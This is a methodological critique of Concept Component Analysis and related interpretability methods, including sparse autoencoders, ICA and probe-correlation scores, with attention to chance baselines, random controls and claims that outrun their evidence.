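Sparse ConCA computes a vector of features $\hat z$ from an activation and then rebuilds the activation from the features:

$$\hat z = \mathcal{R}\big(W_e f(x) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat f(x) = W_d\, \hat z + b_d$$

The encoder, $W_e$ and $b_e$, is linear, and so is the decoder, $W_d$ and $b_d$. The step $\mathcal{R}$ is a normalisation or a similar device against overfitting. In the best-performing versions it is LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of all the features for one text and divides by their spread, or GroupNorm, which does this within groups of features. An SAE has a nonlinear function in this place that sets most features to zero. If the method works, each entry of $\hat z$ estimates one log-posterior and each column of $W_d$ estimates a column of the mixing matrix. Training minimises

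$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x)\big\rVert^2 + \alpha\, \big\lVert g(\hat z)\big\rVert_1 \Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the transformed features $g(\hat z)$, weighted by $\alpha$.

An SAE penalises the features themselves, because a value of zero means the feature is absent. A log-posterior of zero instead means the concept value is certain, so Liu and colleagues penalise the exponential of the features, which should be the posterior. They found the exact exponential unstable in training, so they replaced it with smoother functions, mainly SoftPlus, $\log(1 + e^{z})$.

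The argument against penalising the features directly is sound, but the exponential does not do the job either. For one binary concept, the three penalties are:

| Posteriors of the two values | Penalty on the logarithms | Penalty on the exponentials | Penalty with SoftPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 4.62 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.39 | 1 | 0.81 |

Penalising the logarithms favours undecided texts, which is the opposite of what is wanted. Penalising the exponentials has no effect, because each concept's posteriors sum to one, so with $\ell$ concepts the total is $\ell$ for every text. SoftPlus, which replaces the exponential, turns a posterior $p$ into $\log(1 + p)$. The sum of these terms is slightly lower when one value of a concept dominates, so SoftPlus slightly encourages certainty.

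Without normalisation, the penalty can also approach zero while the features stay as mixed as before. Subtracting the same number from every feature shrinks all the exponentials, and changing the constant $b_d$ restores the reconstruction exactly. LayerNorm prevents this only if it lacks the learned shift that it usually includes.

The experiments also suggest that the sparsity penalty matters little. On Pythia-70M, Liu and colleagues tried 21 configurations, with values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 down to 0.00005. The average correlation with the probes stayed between about 0.72 and 0.74, except in the versions with BatchNorm, which standardises each feature across a batch of texts. They did not try $\alpha = 0$, which would show whether sparsity contributes anything.

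The result is even stranger for two of the substitutes, ELU and SELU. For negative $z$, ELU equals $e^{z} - 1$, which approaches −1 for improbable values and reaches 0 for certain ones. A penalty on its absolute value should therefore push features towards certainty, the opposite of what was intended. Yet with GroupNorm, all three functions gave correlations of about 0.725 to 0.73.

Liu and colleagues cite theorems from dictionary learning in the main text to argue that the answer is unique. These theorems assume that the vector multiplied by the matrix is mostly zeros, but log-posteriors are large negative numbers for every improbable value. The theorems also typically require the matrix's columns to be far from parallel or opposite, but under the theorem behind the mixing formula, the two columns of a binary concept are exactly opposite. In an appendix, they acknowledge that it is unclear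 whether the mixing matrix meets the conditions for unique recovery, and describe their guarantee as holding only "up to the linear mixtures".

### Agreement with probes

Liu and colleagues trained ConCA and three kinds of SAE, each with 32,768 features, on last-layer activations from 200 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. To score each method, they trained a linear probe for each of the 27 word-pair concepts, correlated its outputs with every feature, and matched each concept to a different feature to maximize the total correlation. This scheme comes from *I Predict Therefore I Am*, where Liu and colleagues used it to compare four SAEs, whose average correlations were all below 0.8.

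The table gives the average correlation over the 27 concepts. A top-k SAE keeps only the $k$ largest features for each activation, with $k = 32$ here. A p-annealing SAE starts with an ordinary penalty and gradually brings it closer to a count of the active features.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConCA with LayerNorm | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
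| ConCA with GroupNorm | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| ConCA with BatchNorm | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| p-annealing SAE | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Top-k SAE | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

On Pythia-2.8B, ConCA with LayerNorm scored 0.807, the p-annealing SAE 0.761 and the top-k SAE 0.707. These gaps are much larger than the differences between training runs, so the ranking is not the result of one unusual run. But ConCA with BatchNorm scored 0.763, almost the same as the p-annealing SAE, and the two are close in every other model too. The theory does not distinguish between kinds of normalisation, so it cannot fully explain why the LayerNorm version leads.

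ConCA also did best on the 23 concepts that Liu and colleagues added later, most clearly in the smallest model. Some of the word pairs for these concepts isolate them poorly. The example for true and false is "earth" and "flat-earth", and for real and fictional it is "doctor" and "wizard".

### Are the features log-posteriors?

A log-posterior cannot be positive, so its exponential cannot exceed one. If ConCA's features were log-posteriors, their exponentials could not grow large enough to cause the instability that led to SoftPlus. A constant added to each feature could explain positive values, since the decoder can absorb it. But training doesn't group the features into concepts or make the exponentials in a group sum to one, so no feature is marked as "past", with "present" and "future" as its alternatives.

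LayerNorm causes a further problem because it divides the features for each text by their spread. If one text gave twice as much evidence as another on every concept, and the constants were zero, both would get the same features. This matters less at the last layer, where the network has usually normalised the activations already. LayerNorm also seems unnecessary for a high score, since a version that used dropout instead was among those that scored 0.72 to 0.74 on Pythia-70M. Dropout randomly removes features during training and leaves the encoder linear afterwards.

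In a separate experiment on the same model, Liu and colleagues kept the exponential stable by clamping the activations to a fixed range. Across four ranges, the correlation was between 0.701 and 0.706, compared with 0.732 for SoftPlus without clamping. The reconstruction error was also higher with the exponential. They take this as support for using SoftPlus instead. But the result fits poorly with the theory, because the exponential is the function that turns log-posteriors into posteriors. The difference is small, and clamping or training difficulties might explain it.

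The reference values also differ from log-posteriors. They are outputs of logistic regressions, which the printed algorithm applies to the same words it trained them on. A linear classifier in 2,560 dimensions can usually separate 100 words perfectly however they are labeled, so its outputs may partly reflect chance properties of those words. Even with perfect probes, the correlation would provide little evidence about the scale. Suppose the outputs are 3, 4 and 5 for three past-tense words and −3, −4 and −5 for three present-tense words. A feature that is 1 for every past-tense word and 0 for every present-tense word correlates with them at 0.98, although it encodes only the label, not the degree of evidence.

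The paper also describes the scoring in two ways. In the main text, the correlation is with the features themselves, but the algorithm in the appendix exponentiates the features first, including those of the SAEs. This can heavily penalise a good SAE feature. If the probe gives 4 for three words and −4 for three others, and the feature is 5, 8 and 12 for the first three and zero for the rest, the correlation is 0.90. After exponentiation, the largest value is far greater than the others and the correlation falls to 0.46. LayerNorm keeps ConCA's features within a narrower range, so exponentiation probably distorts them less.

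### How high chance could reach

One of the 27 concepts, the change from a pronoun to its possessive, has only four word pairs, such as "he" and "his". With eight words and 32,768 features to choose from, some feature will fit very well by accident. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, analyse this kind of matching. If the features are pure noise, the best correlation among $m$ features over $n$ samples grows roughly as

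$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \log m}{n}}$$

They consider such scores unreliable once $m/n$ exceeds 0.1. For a concept with 50 word pairs, $m/n$ here is about 328.

The formula is a rough guide and gives more than 1 for eight words, but the exact distribution for normally distributed noise gives usable estimates. They assume that each correlation runs over the words of one concept, which the printed algorithm does not state clearly:

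| Concept | Number of words | Typical best match for 32,768 noise features |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun to possessive | 8 | 0.97 |
| Small to big | 50 | 0.54 |
| Verb to past tense | 100 | 0.40 |
| German to Spanish | 456 | 0.19 |

Noise would score about 0.38 on average across all 27 concepts. The pronoun concept accounts for 0.036 of that average, so it alone probably could not produce ConCA's lead of 0.046 over the p-annealing SAE. If each correlation were instead computed over all 4,048 words at once, noise would score only about 0.07.

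However, pure noise is too weak a comparison. The features and the probe outputs both come from the same activations, so even a random feature picks up some of what the probe measures. Suppose the activations for a concept's words vary equally in 20 directions and hardly at all in any other, and the probe measures one of the 20. The best of 32,768 random linear features would then typically correlate with the probe at about 0.77, or about 0.92 if there were only ten directions. Real activations vary unequally, and a probe may rely on a direction with little variance, which would lower these numbers. Still, an untrained encoder could plausibly score close to the trained ones.

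Sparse features have less of this advantage. A top-k SAE with 32 active features can have at most 256 features active over eight words, whereas all 32,768 ConCA features vary. Being zero for most words also limits a sparse feature's score. A feature that is active for one word out of 100 can correlate with an evenly split label at no more than 0.10. One that is equally active for exactly half of the past-tense words, and for nothing else, reaches 0.58. That feature may well represent something real, such as the past tense of irregular verbs, but it would score as a poor match. Some of ConCA's lead could therefore come from its features being dense.

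Liu and colleagues also count how many features change markedly within a word pair, and find fewer in ConCA. That comparison has a similar problem, because they rank the values of all the features, and a top-k SAE feature that switches on jumps from the large group of zeros to the top 0.1 per cent.

A suitable baseline would be an untrained ConCA with a random encoder and the same LayerNorm and matching. The researcher should also choose each feature using half of a concept's word pairs and measure the correlation on the other half. If trained ConCA still scored well above the random encoder, the training would have found directions specific to the concepts. *Who Guards the Guardians?* recommends reporting a random encoder with every score of this kind.

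*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with a similar baseline, SAEs trained with some parts frozen at random values. The partly frozen SAEs did about as well as the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, in a test that predicts labels from a few features, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, in a test of targeted edits.

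### Tests that do not match features to word pairs

Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the extracted features, using 4 to 128 examples from each of 113 datasets. They measured how often a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one. ConCA often scored higher than the SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. It outscored them more consistently on eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they had been translated or had names changed.

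These results would be more informative with a classifier trained on the raw activations as a baseline. ConCA's features keep most of what is in an activation, while a top-k SAE discards everything outside its 32 strongest features. Better transfer could mean that ConCA separates concepts well, or just that it loses less information.

In a patching test, they replaced 10,000 activations of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions and compared the model's predictions before and after. The predictions changed least with BatchNorm ConCA and most with the top-k SAEs. This shows that the reconstructed sum is accurate, but not that the individual features are correct, because replacing the features $\hat z$ with $R\hat z$ and the decoder $W_d$ with $W_d R^{-1}$ would scramble every feature without changing any predictions.

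A synthetic experiment comes closest to testing recovery, because the hidden concepts are known. They are five binary variables with random dependencies between them. A small network learns to predict a masked part of the data from the rest, and its representation has ten entries, one for each value of each variable. The average correlation with probe outputs was 0.813 (standard deviation 0.031) for ConCA and 0.635 (standard deviation 0.046) for a p-annealing SAE.

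This lead is larger than the one in the language models. But the comparison is again with probes, although Bayes's rule would give the exact posteriors in a system this small. The dependencies between the variables may also inflate both scores. *Who Guards the Guardians?* proves that when the hidden variables are strongly correlated, the matching score approaches 1 even for features that mix them all. This experiment's random graphs average ten links, the most that five variables can have, so every variable is directly linked to all the others.

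Even a correct sparsity assumption doesn't guarantee that an SAE will recover the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-entry activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while three other designs recovered almost none. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, the top-k SAE recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent. All four still explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so measuring reconstruction alone would not have revealed the failure.

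### Learning from differences

Sparse shift autoencoders avoid part of the problem by working with differences between pairs of activations. If two texts agree on a concept, its contribution cancels in the difference, so the method has to separate only the concepts that vary within pairs. The total number of concepts can exceed the number of dimensions, as long as the concepts that vary within pairs have linearly independent directions. As in ConCA, the encoder and decoder are linear apart from constants, but the sparsity limit applies to the estimated changes in concepts.

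To prove the guarantee, Joshi and colleagues first show that perfect reconstruction alone recovers the changes only up to an unknown invertible matrix, the ambiguity described above. They then add the sparsity limit. Any mixing of the concepts would push the average number of changes above this limit, so only the order and scale of the concepts remain unknown.

In the two-concept example, the log-odds for past and plural change by $(0, t)$ for a pair that differs only in number. In the scrambled version, which tracks $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$ and $\lambda_2$, the two values change by $(t, t)$ for the same pair. For a pair that differs only in tense, one value changes in either version. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, an average of 1 value changes per pair in the true version and 1.5 in the scrambled version.

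The proof assumes that activations are exactly linear in the concepts and that the sizes of the changes vary continuously. It also requires that no two concepts always change together, which is hard to reconcile with the mixing formula. If negative reviews are more often ironic, evidence that a review is negative also raises the log-odds of irony, so the two concepts may never change separately. The method could then return the combined direction for both. Because the scale is unknown, even a perfect result would not show that the recovered quantities are log-odds.

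In experiments on Gemma-2-2B, Joshi and colleagues used the same kind of matching score as ConCA. Their method's lead was largest on simple word data with two correlated concepts, where it scored 0.905, compared with 0.576 for the best SAE and 0.775 for a supervised linear probe. Its advantage over the SAE was smaller on real data. On examples of a model refusing requests, their method scored 0.623, the best SAE 0.612 and the probe 0.900. The theory requires as many features as there are varying concepts, but that number is unknown for ordinary text, so they used as many features as the activation has entries. In a separate test, using more features than varying concepts substantially lowered the matching score but improved steering.

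### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a much older method for the same problem, and it needs neither pairs nor sparsity. It first subtracts the average activation, then whitens the data, stretching and rotating it until its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Only a rotation remains unknown. A sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so ICA looks for the rotation whose components are as far from Gaussian as possible. If the whitened data were Gaussian, this would not work, because every rotation would look the same.

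The classical guarantee for ICA is as strong as the one for sparse shift autoencoders. ICA recovers the components up to their order and scale, including sign, provided that the components are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and they don't outnumber the dimensions. But the mixing formula allows concepts to depend on one another, and ICA cannot correctly recover concepts that do. Whitening forces the recovered components to be uncorrelated, so if the log-odds of negative sentiment and irony are correlated across texts, ICA can't return both.

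In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) apply ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using one million activations per layer. Standard ICA often failed to converge, so they scaled every activation to length one and accepted a result once 95 per cent of the components were stable. These changes raised the number of usable layers in GPT-2 Small from 2 to 10 out of 12. The method gives each component separate reading and writing directions, as the mixing formula does.

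The components were competitive with public SAEs at predicting labels from a few features. When Liu and Han removed small or medium numbers of components, the effects were also more specific to the targeted concept than with those SAEs. Liu and Han treat the components as useful directions and do not interpret them as log-posteriors.

ICA would make a good comparison for ConCA on the 27 concepts. Its components are dense, like ConCA's features, but Pythia-2.8B would yield at most 2,560 of them, so chance matches would be less likely. If ICA scored about as well, neither the exponential penalty nor the large number of features would be needed to explain ConCA's correlations.

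## What an exploratory reading can and cannot establish

The suggestion that texts with similar concept values cluster along affine subspaces is one sentence in the last appendix of *Concept Component Analysis*. Liu and colleagues write there that the mixing matrix "may induce a geometric structure" of this kind. They add that "these interpretations are exploratory" and that the geometry may depend on a model's architecture, its data and its training objective. The appendix reports no experiment, and its suggestions differ in how closely they follow from the formula:

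| Suggestion in the appendix | Does the mixing formula imply it? | Did the paper measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Activations combine log-posteriors linearly | It is the formula itself | Only some of the theorem's conditions |
| Texts that differ in one concept differ along that concept's column | For a binary concept, if no other evidence changes | No |
| Differences across rows correspond to steering vectors | No | No |
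| Texts with similar concept values cluster along affine subspaces | Only that texts with equal posteriors lie in one | No |
| This geometry could explain why ConCA works | No | It measured ConCA's success, but not the cause |

The formula does not justify the word "cluster", because it limits where activations can lie but not how many texts have activations in each place. Suppose that the log-odds for the past tense are spread evenly between −5 and 5. Each text's activation then lies in a flat set with those of other texts that have the same log-odds, but these flat sets are stacked without gaps, so there are no clusters. Clusters would appear if most texts made the tense clear and did so about equally strongly, but that is an assumption about the texts rather than the network.

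Other parts of the appendix rest on analogy. Liu and colleagues connect the matrix to the linear representation hypothesis, steering vectors and the arithmetic of word vectors. The resemblance makes the formula more plausible but doesn't test it, because researchers knew about these patterns long before anyone derived the formula, and the account based on gradient descent also predicts shared directions.

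The caveat about architecture, data and training objective could mean that different networks have different mixing matrices, which doesn't weaken the suggestion because the theorem allows for that. It could also mean that some networks lack the flat structure altogether. In that case, the suggestion makes no prediction about any particular network, since a defender could blame every failure on the architecture. A testable version would have to specify which networks it covers. For example, it might include models trained only to predict the next token and exclude chatbots with further training on human ratings.

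### What such a reading is for

A speculative reading is useful if it gives other researchers something to look for. In 2023 Kaarel Hänni published a framework of this kind on the forum LessWrong, on behalf of a team of six. Hänni proposes writing down relations that a concept must satisfy and then searching the activations for a feature that satisfies them, instead of training a probe, which requires known labels. For truth, a statement and its negation should get opposite scores, and one of the two should be scored as clearly true. Log-odds satisfy the first relation exactly, because exchanging $p$ and $1-p$ only reverses their sign.

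Collin Burns and colleagues had found a feature like this in 2022, and it correlated fairly well with whether statements were true. But Hänni built the framework around that result, so it can't also count as a test of the framework. Hänni warns at the start of the post that nobody had yet run the proposed experiments, except those that predate the framework, and that the idea might lead to nothing in practice.

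Hänni also describes a case where the relations are too weak to identify the concept. To find out what a model values, one could look for a feature whose value for a gamble is the probability-weighted average of its values for the outcomes. Utility has this property, but so does the expected amount of anything else. A coin flip between two apples and six gives four apples on average, so a feature that tracks the expected number of apples would also qualify.

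The appendix by Liu and colleagues is harder to build on than Hänni's post, which gives relations that a reader could turn into a program. The appendix describes a shape but doesn't name a model, a concept or a measurement that would be evidence against that description.

### Many explanations can fit perfectly

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the exclusive-or of two inputs. They looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right output on their own, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

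Méloux and colleagues found that interventions didn't settle which of two algorithms a network used to compute exclusive-or. They looked for groups of neurons that could correspond to each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with their values from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would under that algorithm. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

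When the hidden layers grew from two neurons wide to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Keeping only the simplest interpretations still left more than one.

Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks, and a language model has to satisfy far more demands at once. Those demands could reduce the number of possible explanations, which fell as the researchers trained networks on more logic gates at the same time, up to four. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

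Part of the mixing formula's ambiguity is known in advance, because any invertible matrix turns one perfect mixture into another. A researcher can still make claims that are true of every version. The smallest flat set that contains a given group of activations is the same for every mixture, as is its number of dimensions, but the direction labelled "past" can differ. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic view, on which it doesn't matter if several explanations fit, as long as they help people predict or control the network. Someone who takes this view can report a mixture that predicts the activations, but has no grounds for calling it the only one.

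### Concepts in untrained networks

Researchers often score SAE features by how well a language model can describe them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model read texts in which a feature was active and described the feature. A language model then had to use this description to tell texts in which the right tokens were marked from texts in which the wrong ones were.

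The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions did noticeably worse in the smallest. Heap and colleagues also included a control in which each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, and its scores were close to chance.

Even a random network passes on each token's own vector, so an SAE can find features for individual words in it. One feature from a random network responded to "tasks" and another to "small", and both are easy to describe. This may explain why the description scores did not separate trained models from random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this range as an entropy, which did separate the two kinds of model. They say explicitly that their results don't show that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

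Liu and colleagues compared ConCA with SAEs only on trained networks. A copy of Pythia with random weights might also produce high correlations, because the procedure, as printed, computes them on the same words it used to train the probes. Without that comparison, a high correlation does not show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

### Choices made after seeing the data

*Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that statisticians sometimes use the term "double dipping" for choosing a question and answering it with the same data. Suppose a researcher checks 20 layers for a geometric pattern, with a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If the pattern did not exist and the layers were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 per cent, so a paper that presented only the best layer would look convincing more often than not.

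*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, after randomising all its weights. For 300 sentences from film reviews, some combinations of layer and direction still correlated with sentiment at the usual significance threshold. The paper deliberately omits the correction, which it predicts would remove these correlations, and treats this as the easy case. The correction does not remove some other effects, which are much larger than chance but no larger than in a random network.

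The choice of which version of a probe to keep is less visible than the choice of a layer, but it can also affect the result. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) tests, in 22 families of models, whether a network's routing, its selection of the parts that process each input, contains information about uncertainty that its output does not. When the researchers kept the version of each probe that had the best accuracy during training, adding the routing data improved predictions by up to 0.069 nats, which is like raising the probability given to the right answer by about 7 per cent. But no family passed the full set of checks that the researchers had specified in advance. A positive control passed in all 22 families, so the checks were possible to pass. Six combinations passed a simpler comparison with shuffled data but failed the full set, so the shuffled comparison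 alone would have been misleading.

In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu and colleagues also picked the most promising of their 21 versions of ConCA partly by their scores on the 27 word-pair concepts, then compared these versions with SAEs on the same concepts. This probably had little effect on the comparison, because most versions scored about the same and ConCA also led on the 23 additional concepts, which were not used to choose the versions.

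The oldest and simplest remedy, according to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026), is to split the data. A researcher could use one part to choose the layer, the concepts and the number of directions, and the other to test them. For language, the two parts should contain different verbs and sentence patterns, or a result that depends on the wording could pass the test. Results in related work are often sensitive to such details. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes to the inputs or settings can produce very different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that paraphrasing the prompts can be enough to change the circuit.

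### From reading to use

Suppose activations have two entries and the second is zero for every natural text. One network's output equals the first entry, and another's equals the first entry plus five times the second. The two networks behave identically on all natural texts, but adding (0, 1) to the activation changes nothing in the first network and raises the output by 5 in the second. No probe or correlation computed from natural texts could reveal this difference. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this result in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* The result is especially relevant to the affine claim, because the fewer dimensions the activations occupy, the more directions there are in which natural texts provide no information about the network's response.

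Guo and colleagues also measured how much this matters in practice, using four model-SAE pairs from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on another 1,755. They switched off one feature at a time and compared the change in the answer's log-probability with predictions from a linear probe and from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations. When switching off a feature changed the log-probability, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent.

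The probe did worse than chance, probably partly because of its design. It used only the activation at the final token, so it predicted no change for features that were active only at earlier tokens. A probe that covered all the tokens might do better, but the mathematical problem would remain.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while switching off the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They say they picked this example after the main analysis, so it illustrates their result but doesn't add to the evidence.

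Features that people find easy to understand are not necessarily better for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared each SAE's interpretability with how much its steering improved when the researchers selected its best features. The rank correlation was −0.07, where zero means no relationship.

At the last layer, this problem takes a different form. Adding a vector $v$ to the activation that enters the softmax changes the log-ratio of two tokens by exactly

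$$v^\top\big(g(y_1) - g(y_2)\big)$$

so the effect can be calculated from the token vectors alone. If the differences between token vectors span the whole space, as the diversity condition requires, every direction affects some prediction, including a direction chosen at random. It is therefore not much of a discovery that the output depends on a given direction. The interesting question is whether the effects are the right ones. A direction for the past tense should favour "was" over "is" and "were" over "are", without favouring "was" over "were". In earlier layers there is no such shortcut, and a researcher has to change the activation and run the rest of the network.

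### When the exploratory label is a fair defence

One could object that these standards are too strict, because researchers would propose few new ideas if each had to come with interventions and a plan fixed in advance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this. It asks for random baselines and measures of uncertainty, but excludes exploratory work from its framework because the purpose of such work is to generate hypotheses to test.

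The defence works as long as nobody uses the speculation as evidence. Liu and colleagues meet this condition when they describe the geometry in the appendix. They are less careful in the main text, where they say that ConCA's lead over SAEs is "mainly due to the theoretical grounding of ConCA". They did not test this causal claim against alternatives such as the greater density of ConCA's features. The label on the appendix doesn't cover this claim. The appendix also can't support it by offering the same theory as a possible explanation of ConCA's success, since that success is what needs explaining.

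Exploratory work should also include simple checks, such as shuffling the labels or applying a random rotation to the activations, since neither requires retraining the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 random comparisons are enough to get below the usual p-value threshold of 0.05, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048. A pattern that looks just as strong in the random versions is a poor guide to what others should investigate.

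### Choosing the words

A careful author could match the wording to the evidence as follows, with tense as the example:

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| A derivation, but no measurement | "If the mixing formula holds, texts with equal log-odds for the past lie in one affine subspace." |
| A measured pattern that other accounts also predict | "The activations are consistent with an additive mixture." |
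| A probe that works on new verbs, and clearly better than in a random copy of the model | "A linear probe can read tense from this layer." |
| A prediction, fixed in advance, that holds for new combinations of concepts | "In this layer, tense and number combine additively within the stated margin of error." |
| An intervention that changes the tense of new outputs and little else | "Moving activations along this direction changes the tense." |
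| Swapping in the tense component from another text changes the output to match, removing it impairs the choice of tense, and random changes of equal size do neither | "The model uses this component to choose the tense." |

Stronger evidence that a model uses a component does not strengthen the case that the component combines additively with others. A model could rely on a component for tense that changes with the number of the noun, in which case the two would not be additive. It could also combine tense and number additively in a layer where later computation ignores both. Even in the bottom row, "this component" is safer than "the component", because the network may have other ways to do the same job.

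The sentence about clusters belongs in the top row. A more exact version would be: "If the mixing formula holds at the last layer, texts with equal posteriors for a concept lie in a common affine subspace. We have not tested this."
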